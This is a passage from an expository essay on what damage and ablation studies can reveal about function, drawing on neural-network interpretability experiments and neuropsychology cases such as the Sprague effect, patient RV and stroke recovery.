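One study trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The study then tested every circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 circuits still computed XOR perfectly. When it interpreted the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, it found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

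They also worked in the other direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and searching for units whose activity matched the steps of each. They tested the matches by swapping activity between inputs, and found 159 perfect ones, including some for each algorithm. So swapping activity, which is more informative than deletion, did not produce a unique answer either.

In further experiments they varied the number of units in each hidden layer. The medians rose steeply:

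| Method | 2 units per layer | 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find circuits, then interpret them | 38 explanations | 910,000 explanations |
| Choose an algorithm, then locate it | 8 explanations | 3,700 explanations |

No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

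These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one connection count separately, so the 85 circuits represent fewer than 85 fundamentally different mechanisms. But some of the explanations do describe different algorithms, and the standard tests cannot distinguish between them.

Much of the trouble comes from redundancy, which Glymour had set aside with A6. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Components A and B both copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Either component alone reproduces the behaviour, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them because they are equally small. But if a researcher sets either component to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which shows that the network uses both.

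Deletion could also reveal that either A or B is enough to produce an output of 1, but only if the researcher removes both together as well as separately. Removing either one alone does nothing, while removing both stops the output from ever being 1. A researcher who deletes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites Heimersheim and Nanda for the general rule that disrupting one component at a time finds every link in a chain, but finding parallel routes requires starting from a disrupted network and restoring one component at a time.

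Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that deletion and patching can disagree completely in such cases. Suppose a network answers "yes" when two components' contributions total more than 2.5. On one prompt each component contributes 3, and on another each contributes 1.

| Experiment | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, intact | 3 + 3 = 6 | Yes |
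| First prompt, one component ablated | 3 + 0 = 3 | Yes |
| Second prompt, intact | 1 + 1 = 2 | No |
| Second prompt, one component ablated | 1 + 0 = 1 | No |
| Second prompt, one component patched from the first | 3 + 1 = 4 | Yes |

Ablating either component alone does not change the answer, so neither appears to matter. But patching either one into the second prompt does change it, so each appears to decide the answer. The results differ even though nothing in the network has compensated for the ablation, because ablation measures how much a component contributes, while patching measures how much its contribution differs between two prompts.

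Nobody can test every combination of parts in a large language model, so researchers either search for circuits or study only a few components. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met in the park, Tom handed the ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. When the researchers set every other connection to zero, each circuit always gave the right name the higher score. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

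Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation. Their own measurements make this less clear. When they removed the first circuit from the full network, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though more than nine tenths of the second circuit remained. If the two were simply alternatives, the second should have kept accuracy high. The 11 shared connections also scored over 90% by themselves, so they look rather like a common core. Chen and colleagues reply that if they split the task into two sentence patterns, they can find good circuits for each that avoid the three most important shared connections. Their search through some 32,500 connections may also have assembled routes that can do the task but that the intact network doesn't use.

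Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. He asked three small language models questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from The Lion King to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. He then patched in activity from a question about the first step alone, to see whether the model would rank "Simba" above "Scar". Patching all 12 neurons had this effect in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. In those 28 cases, a smaller subset of one to eight neurons was enough, and 17 of them had two such subsets with no neurons in common. These alternatives were more common when the model had been less confident in its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

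Measuring every part separately cannot replace testing combinations. *FlyHack* (2026) ranked the connections in ten versions of a 604-connection model of the fly's visual system by the effect of deleting each one. With all other connections set to zero, the model typically needed the top 320 to detect motion, whereas a few should have been enough if the individual effects revealed the mechanism.

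Researchers disagree about how much this variety matters. If all the circuits for a task perform the same computation, finding any one of them shows how the network does the task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites work by Bayat Makou and colleagues, who varied the inputs within one task and found circuits that differed in structure but performed the same computation. The paper's own experiments varied defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both results could be right, since a network may use one mechanism for a task while different methods of analysis identify different parts of it.

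## How a loss changes the way surviving parts work

Glymour's calculations assume that whatever survives the damage goes on working as before. The British psychologist Richard Gregory thought that machines often don't behave this way. He pointed out that a radio may start to howl when someone removes a part, but that doesn't mean the part was a howl suppressor. In an interview for Web of Stories, Gregory complained that when a symptom appears after the loss of some brain tissue, many neurologists assume that the tissue used to prevent it. In his view, removing a part leaves a different machine, and each remaining part works differently because it is now in "a different internal environment".

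He first presented the argument at an early meeting on cybernetics and made the example more specific in a 1961 chapter. There, the missing part is a resistor, and removing any one of several resistors in quite different places in the circuit can make the radio howl.

Removing a resistor can make a radio howl even though every remaining part works properly. A radio howls when part of an amplifier's output leaks back into its input and grows with each pass. Suppose the amplifier multiplies its input by 20 and 4% of its output leaks back. A stray signal of 100 units at the output returns to the input as 4 units and comes out as 80, then as 64 on the next pass, and soon dies away. Now suppose someone removes a resistor that was limiting the amplification, so that the amplifier multiplies by 30. The same 4 units come out as 120, then as 144 on the next pass, and the signal grows until the radio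 howls. Subtractivity still holds, because the leak was already there and the removal added nothing to the circuit.

Gregory accepted that broad abilities such as vision have their own places in the brain, but he objected to working out what each piece of the brain does by removing it. He asked how anyone could understand a brain that way if the method fails for a gadget. This seems too pessimistic for someone who has the circuit diagram, since an engineer who knows about the leak can predict the howl, though someone who only hears the howl can't infer what the resistor does.

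### Released tissue and silenced tissue

In the nineteenth century, long before Gregory, the neurologist John Hughlings Jackson divided the effects of brain damage into negative symptoms, which are lost abilities, and positive symptoms, which are new behaviours. After a stroke, an arm may be weak, a negative symptom, and also stiff with exaggerated reflexes, a positive one. Jackson reasoned that since dead tissue does nothing, the positive symptoms must come from surviving tissue that the damaged region no longer restrains.

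Gregory warned against accepting this explanation, release from inhibition, too quickly. His warning doesn't rule it out, since one part of a brain can inhibit another, but the symptom alone doesn't establish that it did. A researcher would also want to find the inhibitory connection and show that blocking it is enough to produce the symptom.

Damage can also stop healthy tissue from working. In the early twentieth century the neurologist Constantin von Monakow introduced the term diaschisis for a loss of function in an undamaged region that used to receive input from the damaged one. Kosslyn and Intriligator expect such effects because most connections between areas of the cortex run in both directions, so damage to one area changes the input to many others. The healthy areas may receive too little activation to manage difficult tasks, or may receive spurious signals. Kosslyn and Intriligator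 therefore doubt that a patient's performance is simply normal performance minus the contribution of one part.

Diaschisis is probably harder to notice than release. A stiff arm or a howling radio is obviously doing something new, whereas a patient with diaschisis just seems to have lost one more ability. Observers then naturally assume that the damaged region was responsible for that ability.

### The Sprague effect

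The clearest evidence that healthy tissue can cause a deficit comes from cats with two lesions. A cat normally turns its eyes, head, ears and body towards something that appears at the edge of its vision. This orienting response depends partly on the superior colliculi, a pair of midbrain structures, one on each side. In *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior* (1966), James Sprague reported the effects of removing all the visual cortex on one side of the brain, along with much of the surrounding cortex.

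If the lesion was on the left, the cat no longer responded to anything on its right. Researchers usually explained this as the loss of visual signals that the cortex needs, and most considered the blindness permanent. Sprague then removed the right superior colliculus, and the cat started responding to things on its right again. Cutting the commissure, the bundle of fibres that joins the two colliculi, had the same effect. A Grantome summary of later research describes the recovery as rapid.

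Sprague concluded that the left colliculus had been able to produce the response all along, but that inhibition from the other side was suppressing it. With invented numbers, suppose the left colliculus needs a total input of at least 3 to turn the head to the right. It receives 4 from the eyes and 6 from the left visual cortex, and inhibition from the other side subtracts 5.

| Condition | Input to the left colliculus | Turns to the right? |
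|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 + 6 − 5 = 5 | Yes |
| Left visual cortex removed | 4 − 5 = −1 | No |
| Inhibition removed as well | 4 | Yes |

Cats need visual cortex to orient only while the inhibition is present, but a researcher who saw only the effect of the first lesion would have concluded that they always need it. The result also violates an assumption behind the usual inference from double dissociations, which is that more damage never improves performance.

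Later experiments make it very unlikely that recovery after surgery reflects new growth, because cooling part of the brain restored orienting faster than a new pathway could plausibly grow. *Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* describes two cats with large lesions of the visual cortex on one side. Cooling one strip of cortex in the opposite hemisphere temporarily silenced it and restored almost normal orienting throughout the blind half of the visual field. Cooling two neighbouring areas had no effect, so the recovery was not a general result of disturbing the healthy hemisphere. In a third cat, cooling the upper layers of the opposite colliculus also restored orienting.

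Sprague seems to have been right that the colliculus was silenced, but his account of what silenced it was not entirely correct. Wallace, Rosenquist and Sprague (1990), in *Ibotenic acid lesions of the lateral substantia nigra restore visual orientation behavior*, explain that cutting the rear half of the commissure restores orienting, even though the fibres whose loss produces this effect do not run from one colliculus to the other. The substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, is a likely source of these fibres. According to *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli*, destroying part of it on the side opposite the cortical lesion also restores orienting.

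In 1966 Sprague apparently made a version of the mistake Gregory described. He removed a colliculus, the inhibition stopped, and he took that colliculus to be its source. The cooling result suggests that the opposite colliculus matters, but it may not be the only source of the inhibition, or even the main one.

The effect also shows that release and diaschisis can occur together. The cortical lesion removes the colliculus's support, which is diaschisis, and leaves the inhibition unopposed. The second lesion then releases the colliculus from that inhibition. *Quiz 7* (2003), from an MIT undergraduate neuroscience course, treats the whole effect as a demonstration of diaschisis.

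It is less clear how much vision the cats recovered. Sprague described the result as a return of vision, but *Perturbation-driven paradoxical facilitation of visuo-spatial function* (Valero-Cabré, Toba and colleagues, 2019) describes the original deficit as one of visually guided attention. A cat that turns towards an object may still be unable to recognise it.

### Patient RV

Kosslyn and Intriligator use a more complicated human case against transparency. RV, a 39-year-old man, had a stroke in the left frontal lobe. The damage extended deep into the brain and probably cut a long bundle of fibres that leads to regions further back. About three months later, a scan of blood flow and oxygen use showed reduced activity in some of those regions, although the stroke had not damaged them directly.

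Kosslyn (1991), in *The Neuropsychology of Imagery Processing*, fully describes how he and his colleagues tested RV. In the main task, RV studied a shape made of black cells in a 4-by-5 grid. The shape disappeared, and a moment later another appeared. RV had to decide whether it was the same or differed by a single cell. The shapes had one, two or three parts, each a straight bar or a corner. RV took longer and made more errors as the number of parts rose. Eight men of similar age took no longer over the complex shapes than over the simple ones.

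Poor memory could not explain this. RV showed the same pattern, though only about half as strongly, when the shape stayed on the screen and he had to say whether an X lay on it. The extra time disappeared in both tasks when the researchers removed the grid lines and left only the four corners of the frame. RV could also remember a complex shape without grid lines and judge whether an X would have fallen on it. On that test, his errors increased less with complexity than the other men's did.

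Kosslyn and Intriligator reject the obvious explanation, which is that RV had lost part of a "feature encoder" (a component that picks out lines and corners) and that grid lines added more features than the damaged encoder could handle. If that were so, RV should have compared two shapes faster overall without the grid lines, but he didn't. Random lines should also have overloaded the encoder, but when the researchers drew them over the shapes, complex shapes did not take him longer than simple ones.

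Their own explanation is that the brain can encode these patterns in two ways, as a whole shape or as the position of each black cell. Both processes run at once, and the response depends on whichever finishes first. Encoding the shape is faster in healthy people, but RV's stroke had slowed it, so encoding positions usually finished first. Encoding positions takes longer when there are more cells, and it requires a grid, because without one there are no cells to locate.

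The table below uses the average number of black cells in the real shapes, but the times are invented. Encoding a shape takes a healthy person 500 milliseconds and RV 1,000. Encoding positions takes everyone 400 milliseconds plus 100 for each cell.

| Parts in the shape | Black cells (average) | Healthy person | RV with the grid | RV without the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.0 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
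| Two | 4.6 | 500 | 860 | 1,000 |
| Three | 5.0 | 500 | 900 | 1,000 |

This explains why the extra time appeared in the grid but not without it, and why removing the grid did not speed RV up. The odd pattern comes from a changed balance between two processes that healthy people also have, not from any single component.

Kosslyn's 1991 account is less favourable to this explanation than the later paper with Intriligator. It reports that in the experiment with random lines, RV's response times rose more with complexity than the other men's did. That result is doubtful, because the printed statistic is *t*(7) = 1.51, and a one-tailed test at the 5% level with eight comparison subjects requires about 1.89. But his errors also rose much more with complexity than theirs did, which is a deficit too. Kosslyn and Intriligator left out these errors and reported only the times, although they had criticised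 Caramazza for recording errors without response times. Kosslyn took the experiment as evidence that RV's encoding of shapes was impaired, and he still considered an overloaded shape process a possible explanation.

The claim that RV's ability to encode positions was intact also has a problem. He was unusually slow to judge whether an X was above or below a bar when the two were close together, and to judge distances close to half an inch. Remembering four positions instead of two slowed him more than it slowed the other men, and so did mentally rotating a shape through a larger angle. The damage may therefore have increased the time he needed for each black cell. If so, the deficit does not come entirely from intact parts.

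RV also said afterwards that he had tried to remember which individual cells were black. This fits the idea that he relied on positions, but leaves open whether he chose to. If he did, his results partly reflect a change of strategy. *Using locations to store shape: An indirect effect of a lesion* (Kosslyn et al., 1993), the journal article on the case, kept the indirect explanation.

### Farah's critique of locality

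In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Martha Farah (1994) made the general argument against the assumption that healthy parts stay the same after other parts are damaged, which she named the locality assumption. She thought researchers made it because they regarded components as informationally encapsulated, meaning that each one works on its own input and has no access to information elsewhere in the mind.

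Farah thought locality was probably false in general, but that researchers could still learn from damage. In place of locality, she proposed assuming that processing is graded, distributed and interactive, meaning that a component can be partly active, many units together represent one thing, and those units influence each other. She applied these assumptions to three well-known dissociations and argued that they led to more plausible theories each time.

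In one dissociation, patients lose knowledge about living things. They can say a good deal about tools and furniture but very little about animals, and may be unable to say either what an animal does or what it looks like. If locality holds, the natural conclusion is that the normal mind has a separate store of knowledge about living things. RV's case might have prompted a similar conclusion, since he failed to name 13% of a set of line drawings, and virtually all of those were of animals.

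Farah and James McClelland had already built a network that suggested another possibility. Of its 80 units for meaning, 60 represented visual properties, such as having stripes, and 20 represented functional properties, such as what a thing does or what people use it for. None were reserved for living or nonliving things. Other units represented names and pictures, and the network learned to connect names, pictures and meanings for ten living and ten nonliving things. The researchers chose the proportions of visual and functional units by asking people to mark visual and functional descriptions in dictionary definitions. Definitions of living things had 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, compared with 1.4 for nonliving things.

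When Farah and McClelland destroyed some of the visual units, the network became much worse at living things than at nonliving things. Destroying functional units mainly affected its performance on nonliving things. Both results are consistent with locality, because living things depend more on visual properties.

Locality failed in the test of functional properties alone. After damage to the visual units, the network also had trouble retrieving the functional properties of living things, even though all the functional units were intact. The units for meaning excite one another, so each one partly depends on the rest of the pattern to become active. A rough calculation shows why this impairment is greater for living things, though it treats all connections between units in a pattern as equally strong, which they were not in the real network.

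| | Living thing | Nonliving thing |
|---|---|---|
| Visual units in the pattern (average) | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Functional units in the pattern (average) | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Other units that support each functional unit | 17.2 | 15.1 |
| Support left after the loss of all visual units | 1.1 (6%) | 5.7 (38%) |

A researcher who tested this network like a patient would find that it had lost both visual and functional knowledge of living things. Under the locality assumption, that would suggest damage to a store of knowledge about living things, but the network has no such store.

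In another of Farah's examples, people with damage to one parietal lobe are slow to notice something on the opposite side of space, especially if a cue has just drawn their attention to the unaffected side. Researchers had inferred that the parietal lobe contains a component for disengaging attention. In Farah's account, no such component is needed, because the two sides of space compete for attention, and when damage weakens one side, the other holds attention for longer. This disturbed balance is much like the one Kosslyn and Intriligator proposed for RV.

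Her remaining example is face recognition. Some people with brain damage can't say whose face they are looking at, but learn to pair the face with its correct name faster than with a wrong one. The damage might have left recognition intact but cut it off from awareness. Farah thought it more likely that the damage impaired recognition itself but left enough knowledge to help on some tests. This example seems to depend more on partial damage than on changes in healthy parts, so it is weaker evidence against locality than the other two.

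One of several objections to Farah's argument is that encapsulated components do not guarantee locality, so evidence against locality is not necessarily evidence against such components. In the dual-route model of reading, for example, the buffer that holds sounds could work normally and still produce nonsense if a damaged route sent it the wrong sounds.

A network that reproduces a deficit shows only that its architecture could be responsible. Kosslyn and Intriligator made the same objection to Caramazza's explanation of patient NG. Farah's claim that her theories are more plausible needs other evidence, such as independent reasons to believe that the brain divides knowledge into visual and functional kinds.

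Later patients have also been difficult to explain with the network. In 1998 Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton described EW, who had lost much of her knowledge of animals but not of fruit and vegetables. She did about equally badly on visual and non-visual questions about animals. Damage to the network's visual units should affect visual knowledge more, and it should not spare fruit and vegetables. Caramazza and Shelton proposed that the brain does have specialised systems for knowledge about animals and plants. The network still shows that a loss of both visual and non-visual knowledge can arise without such systems, but it may not explain every patient.

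### Which claim fails

None of these cases counts against subtractivity. The trouble lies with the other two claims within transparency, locality and constant strategy.

| Case | Subtractivity | Locality | Constant strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprague's cats | Holds | Fails, because a healthy colliculus stops producing a response it can still produce | No evidence of a change |
| RV | Holds | Probably fails, because the stroke reduced activity in distant tissue | May fail, because he tried to remember single cells |
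| Farah and McClelland's network | Holds | Fails, because intact functional units lose support | Does not apply |

Whether locality fails depends partly on what it means for a component to work "as before". In the network, each surviving unit still adds up its inputs and responds by the same rule. The left colliculus of Sprague's cats may well have done the same, since it produced the response again as soon as the inhibition stopped. If locality only requires components to keep following the same rules, these cases don't refute it.

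To interpret a patient's errors, researchers need each surviving component to contribute to performance as it did before the damage. But a component that still follows the same rule may contribute much more or much less when its input changes. To predict the difference, researchers have to know how the components influence each other, which is often what the study was meant to discover.

An experimenter can sometimes overcome this problem by intervening again. Cooling healthy tissue in the cats showed directly that its activity was keeping them from orienting. A scan of RV's brain showed that some distant tissue was less active than normal, but could not show whether that tissue was responsible for his slow responses.

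## Recovery, backup routes and new strategies after brain damage

Neuropsychologists usually wait until a patient's condition is stable before testing, so the brain has had months or years to adapt. People often regain some reading or speech in that time, and scans show activity in areas where healthy people show little during the same tasks. Critics have taken such scans as evidence against subtractivity, but whether they are right depends on what the newly active tissue is doing.

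### Four possible outcomes

Fischer-Baum and Campana imagine a brain with three regions. A stroke destroys region X. Region Y lies next to it, and region Z is its counterpart in the other hemisphere. There are then four possibilities:

- Simple subtraction: the function of X is gone, and Y and Z go on doing what they always did.
- Takeover without cost: Y or Z starts to perform X's function, perhaps less efficiently, and still does its own job as well as before.
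- Takeover at a cost: Y or Z starts to perform X's function and gets worse at its own.
- A new kind of function: Y or Z starts to process information in a way that no region did before the stroke.

They judge the consequences as follows:

| Outcome | Can patients still reveal the normal architecture? | Can they still reveal where a function is located? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subtraction | Yes | Yes |
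| Takeover without cost | Yes, if some impairment remains | No, because people without X can still perform its function |
| Takeover at a cost | Yes | No, because damage to X also impairs the function of Y or Z |
| New kind of function | No | No |

Only the last outcome violates subtractivity, and they think it is rare because other methods so often support conclusions drawn from patients.

A scan can show new activity even when damage has only removed part of the system. Suppose healthy people have two pathways for reading, an efficient one through region X and a poor one through region Z that they rarely need. After a stroke in X, a patient depends on Z, which becomes more active although its function has not changed. The neuroscientist Jordan Grafman called this compensatory masquerade.

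A healthy brain region that takes over a damaged region's function might perform its original function less well. Something similar seems to happen when people learn to read. In people who cannot read, part of the left hemisphere responds strongly to faces. As they learn, the same tissue begins to respond to written words and responds less to faces.

### What the right hemisphere does after a left-sided stroke

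Reading is a good test of this scheme. A patch of the left occipitotemporal cortex, on the underside of the brain towards the back, responds more to written words than to other things people see. Damage there can cause pure alexia, in which people can still speak and write but read very slowly. They usually identify a word one letter at a time, so long words take them much longer than short ones. This is a change of strategy, though it relies on letter recognition, which healthy readers also have.

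When people with this damage read in a scanner, the matching region in the right hemisphere is often unusually active. It might have taken over the lost function, or it might be a backup pathway that was always there. It might also be interfering with reading.

Evidence from second strokes suggests that the right hemisphere helps some patients read after damage to the left. Bartolomeo, Bachoud-Lévi and colleagues (1998), in *Disruption of residual reading capacity in a pure alexic patient*, describe a 74-year-old woman who began to read letter by letter after bleeding in the left occipitotemporal region. Seven months later, she had a second bleed in the mirror-image region on the right, and her remaining reading ability deteriorated dramatically. She became slower and less accurate even with single letters. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which uses a magnetic coil on the scalp to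 alter activity in the tissue below, has produced a similar effect temporarily. In one patient with pure alexia, TMS disrupted recovered reading when applied to the right hemisphere but not to the left.

Other results suggest the opposite. In 2005 Margaret Naeser and her colleagues reported that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, got better at naming pictures after TMS suppressed part of the right frontal lobe. As *Taking Sides* explains, the treatment is based on the idea that the right hemisphere inhibits surviving language tissue on the left. If that is correct, these patients resemble Sprague's cats, which recovered a response once the inhibition suppressing it was removed.

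The evidence from TMS is weaker than it first appears. Naeser's 2005 study used an open protocol with no sham treatment for comparison, and the similar case studies listed in *Induction of neuroplasticity and recovery in post-stroke aphasia by non-invasive brain stimulation* had one to seven patients each. *Effect of Low-Frequency Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Naming Abilities*, a randomised trial, compared real with sham stimulation soon after a stroke and found no significant benefit for naming. A later meta-analysis, *Repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation for post-stroke non-fluent aphasia*, concluded that TMS can help people whose speech is not fluent, but it excluded the Naeser group's studies because they lacked suitable controls.

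Both kinds of result can also occur in the same person. A 2025 review, *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood*, describes a woman whose naming improved after TMS suppressed part of her right frontal lobe. Three months later she had a right-hemisphere stroke, and her aphasia got worse. One part of her right hemisphere had apparently been interfering with language while other parts supported it.

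The right hemisphere's role after a stroke also differs from person to person. The review describes a study of 11 people with aphasia, eight of whom activated the lower frontal region on both sides during a language task. Suppressing the region on the right made five of those eight slower or less accurate, but had no such effect on the three who activated only the left.

Reading may also improve without more help from the right hemisphere. *Reading therapy strengthens top–down connectivity in patients with pure alexia* reports on nine patients who trained for six weeks. They read the trained words faster afterwards. Connections around the damaged tissue in the left hemisphere had strengthened, while connections between regions in the right hemisphere had weakened.

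### Testing what the tissue computes

A second stroke can show that a region was helping, but not whether it had taken over a new function or was serving as a backup, because losing it would make reading worse in either case. Fischer-Baum, Jang and Kajander (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroplasticity of Reading Recovery following Chronic Stroke*, tried to distinguish the two possibilities by examining what information the region contains.

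Their method infers what a region represents from which stimuli produce similar activity in it. A region that represents visual shape should respond similarly to "d" and "b", which look alike, while a region that represents letter identity should respond similarly to "d" and "D", which are the same letter. The researchers applied the same reasoning to whole words. They measured the pattern of activity that each word produced, then compared the similarities between patterns with predictions from models of visual and orthographic processing. Orthographic processing deals with the identity and order of letters, whatever their case or font. Earlier work in healthy readers had found orthographic information in the left word region but only visual information in its counterpart on the right.

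They applied the method to CH, a 52-year-old man whose 2008 stroke had damaged 38% of his left hemisphere. In scans from 2014, regions on the right that represent visual information in healthy readers represented orthographic information in CH. The area around the damaged tissue on the left showed a similar but only marginally significant result. This is better evidence for takeover than a change in the amount of activity would be, because a backup pathway that worked as before should still represent visual information.

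But CH did not read like a healthy person with a slightly inefficient word region. He could copy almost any letter, yet named only 26 of 104. He read aloud 48 of 80 common words and none of 20 invented ones. Fischer-Baum and his colleagues suggest that CH may have developed a type of orthographic processing that other readers do not have. They count this as a form of takeover, although in the four-part scheme it looks more like a new kind of function. The match with an orthographic model shows that his right hemisphere distinguished words by their letters, but not that it did so by the normal steps. Nobody had scanned CH in this way before his stroke, so his right hemisphere might already have been unusual.

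### Two explanations for problems with words and faces

When a brain region takes over a lost function and does its original job less well as a result, the change is especially hard to recognise, because it looks like damage to a shared system. *Bilateral hemispheric representation of words and faces* (Behrmann and Plaut, 2012; journal publication 2014) tested four people with pure alexia after left-hemisphere damage and three with prosopagnosia, which is trouble recognising faces despite normal vision, after right-hemisphere damage. If words and faces depend on separate systems in opposite hemispheres, the people with alexia should recognise faces normally and those with prosopagnosia should read normally.

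Both groups had mild but reliable deficits, the people with alexia with faces and the people with prosopagnosia with words, although none of the people with alexia had reported obvious trouble with faces. Behrmann and Plaut concluded that both hemispheres normally process both words and faces, with the left better at words and the right better at faces.

Fischer-Baum and Campana point out that separate systems could produce the same results. After a left-hemisphere stroke, reading might move to the right hemisphere and take up some of the capacity once used for recognizing faces. After a right-hemisphere stroke, face recognition might move to the left at the expense of reading.

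Following patients from the first days after a stroke could help to decide between these explanations. If Behrmann and Plaut are right, the mild deficit should be there from the start. If takeover is responsible, the deficit should appear later, as the more badly damaged ability recovers. The patients who regain the most reading should then tend to lose the most face recognition.

Larger studies do not settle the matter. *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule* examined 64 patients with damage to this part of the brain, and as its title suggests, few had trouble with only one kind of stimulus, which both explanations predict. Selective deficits are more informative because a clear case would count against fully shared mechanisms. Robotham and Starrfelt (2017) argue in *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* that such deficits exist.

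However, some selective deficits follow damage to the unexpected side of the brain. *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions in posterior cerebral artery* reports six stroke patients who had trouble with words but not with faces or objects. Three of them had damage only on the right, and none of those three was left-handed. Takeover at a cost doesn't easily explain these three cases, because the patients' intact face recognition gives no sign of having had to move. It seems more likely that the right hemisphere contributes to normal reading, though perhaps through attention to the whole word rather than recognition of it.

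This dispute also casts doubt on the claim in Fischer-Baum and Campana's table that takeover which impairs a region's original function misleads researchers about location but not about architecture. Behrmann and Plaut used these deficits to argue that words and faces share mechanisms, which is a claim about architecture. If takeover caused their patients' deficits, that argument fails even though subtractivity holds.

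### Patient JB

The patient JB provides some of the best evidence that a damaged brain can keep its normal organisation. When she was in her twenties, surgeons removed a tumour from the left side of her brain, which damaged the area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Like KF, she could repeat only two or three items but had normal long-term memory. Psychologists explain her deficit with a model in which a short-term store holds the sounds of words and a separate rehearsal process refreshes them by silent repetition. JB seemed to have lost the store but kept rehearsal.

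*Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (Paulesu, Shallice and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which JB used rehearsal in a PET scanner, which measures blood flow in the brain. She watched a series of letters and raised a finger whenever a letter's name rhymed with "B". In the comparison task, she judged the shapes of unfamiliar symbols. She got 77% right on the rhyming task, and 90% in its last two blocks, while healthy people average 98%.

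The rhyming task mainly activated Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, as it does in healthy people. The damaged area showed no sign of activity. Paulesu and his colleagues concluded that the logic of subtraction works, at least for this kind of memory.

One complication they discuss is that JB's damage extended well beyond the area they associate with the store, and she had severe aphasia at first. Since she recovered everything except her short-term memory, other tissue must have come to support some of her language. Her memory span may therefore be a good example of subtraction, even though her brain reorganised in other ways.

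Second, JB activated regions on the right that the younger people in the original comparison group did not. The researchers later gave the task to 14 healthy people with an average age of 60. As a group they showed no significant activity in those regions, but eight of the 14 did individually. The activity in JB's right hemisphere may therefore have been normal for her rather than a result of the damage.

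This second comparison is a reason for caution about universality, because a difference between one patient and a group average may only reflect how much healthy people vary. But the PET study has the same limitation as the scans that critics cite against subtractivity. It shows that Broca's area was active in JB, but it doesn't show that the area was doing exactly what it does in other people.

### Backup strategies without any reorganisation

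Even simple subtraction can mislead researchers about architecture if patients find another way to do a task. Chater illustrates this in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* with the tasks of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. A right-handed person normally does both standing up and with the right hand, so the two tasks depend on the same parts of the body. Chater asks what researchers would conclude if they could not see people's bodies, only whether someone completed each task.

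| | Writing on a blackboard | Picking fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Legs and right hand | Legs and right hand |
| Injured right hand | Fails, because the left hand cannot write well | Succeeds with the left hand |
| Injured legs | Succeeds from a chair | Fails, because the fruit is out of reach |

Writing and picking fruit each normally use both components, and the tasks differ only in which component a person can replace. Yet the two injured people show a perfect double dissociation, even under the stricter test of comparing them with each other on each task. Researchers might well conclude, wrongly, that each task needs a component that the other does not.

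In this case nothing in the body has reorganised and subtractivity holds, but the assumption of constant strategy fails. The problem does not arise in Glymour's calculations, which leave out backup routes.

The double dissociation shows that there is more than one component, but not which tasks use them, as with Glymour's rectangles and ovals. Response times can reveal a change of strategy, as they do in letter-by-letter reading, but a backup strategy nearly as fast as the normal one would be much harder to detect.

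### Retraining a damaged network

A fifth possibility is that a stroke destroys only part of region X, and the rest of X relearns its old job. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph (2006), in *Phonological and Surface Dyslexia in a Single PDP Model of Reading*, argue that such relearning explains some of what neuropsychologists see in patients. Researchers who simulate brain damage usually compare a network with patients immediately after damaging it. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph think that a network at that stage resembles a patient on the day of the stroke, and that it should be allowed to recover before the comparison.

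They first tried this with a network with only one route from print to sound. It had 105 units for letters and letter groups, 100 units in a middle layer and 61 units for speech sounds. They trained ten copies on 2,998 one-syllable words until the networks pronounced nearly all of them correctly. Then they deleted some of the middle units and resumed training on the same words.

The most informative results concern irregular words such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "mint". People with surface dyslexia tend to pronounce such words by rule, and they have the most trouble with rare ones. Immediately after the damage, the networks did not show this pattern clearly. They were somewhat worse at rare irregular words, but they were bad at everything else too, and few of their errors came from pronouncing an irregular word by rule.

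Retraining changed this. The table shows average results with 85% of the middle units missing. An epoch is one pass through the whole word list.

| Type of word | Example | Correct just after damage | Correct after 600 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, regular | best | 0% | 92% |
| Common, irregular | break | 0% | 78% |
| Rare, regular | beam | 0% | About 60% |
| Rare, irregular | bowl | 0% | 24% |
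| Invented | beld | 0% | About 60% |

With 75% of the units missing, the recovered networks performed even more like people with surface dyslexia. They read common words almost perfectly, rare regular words with 95% accuracy and invented words with 85%, but got only about half of the rare irregular words right. Just under 70% of their errors on irregular words were regular pronunciations. In some simulations, that share rose from under 10% to over 80% during retraining.

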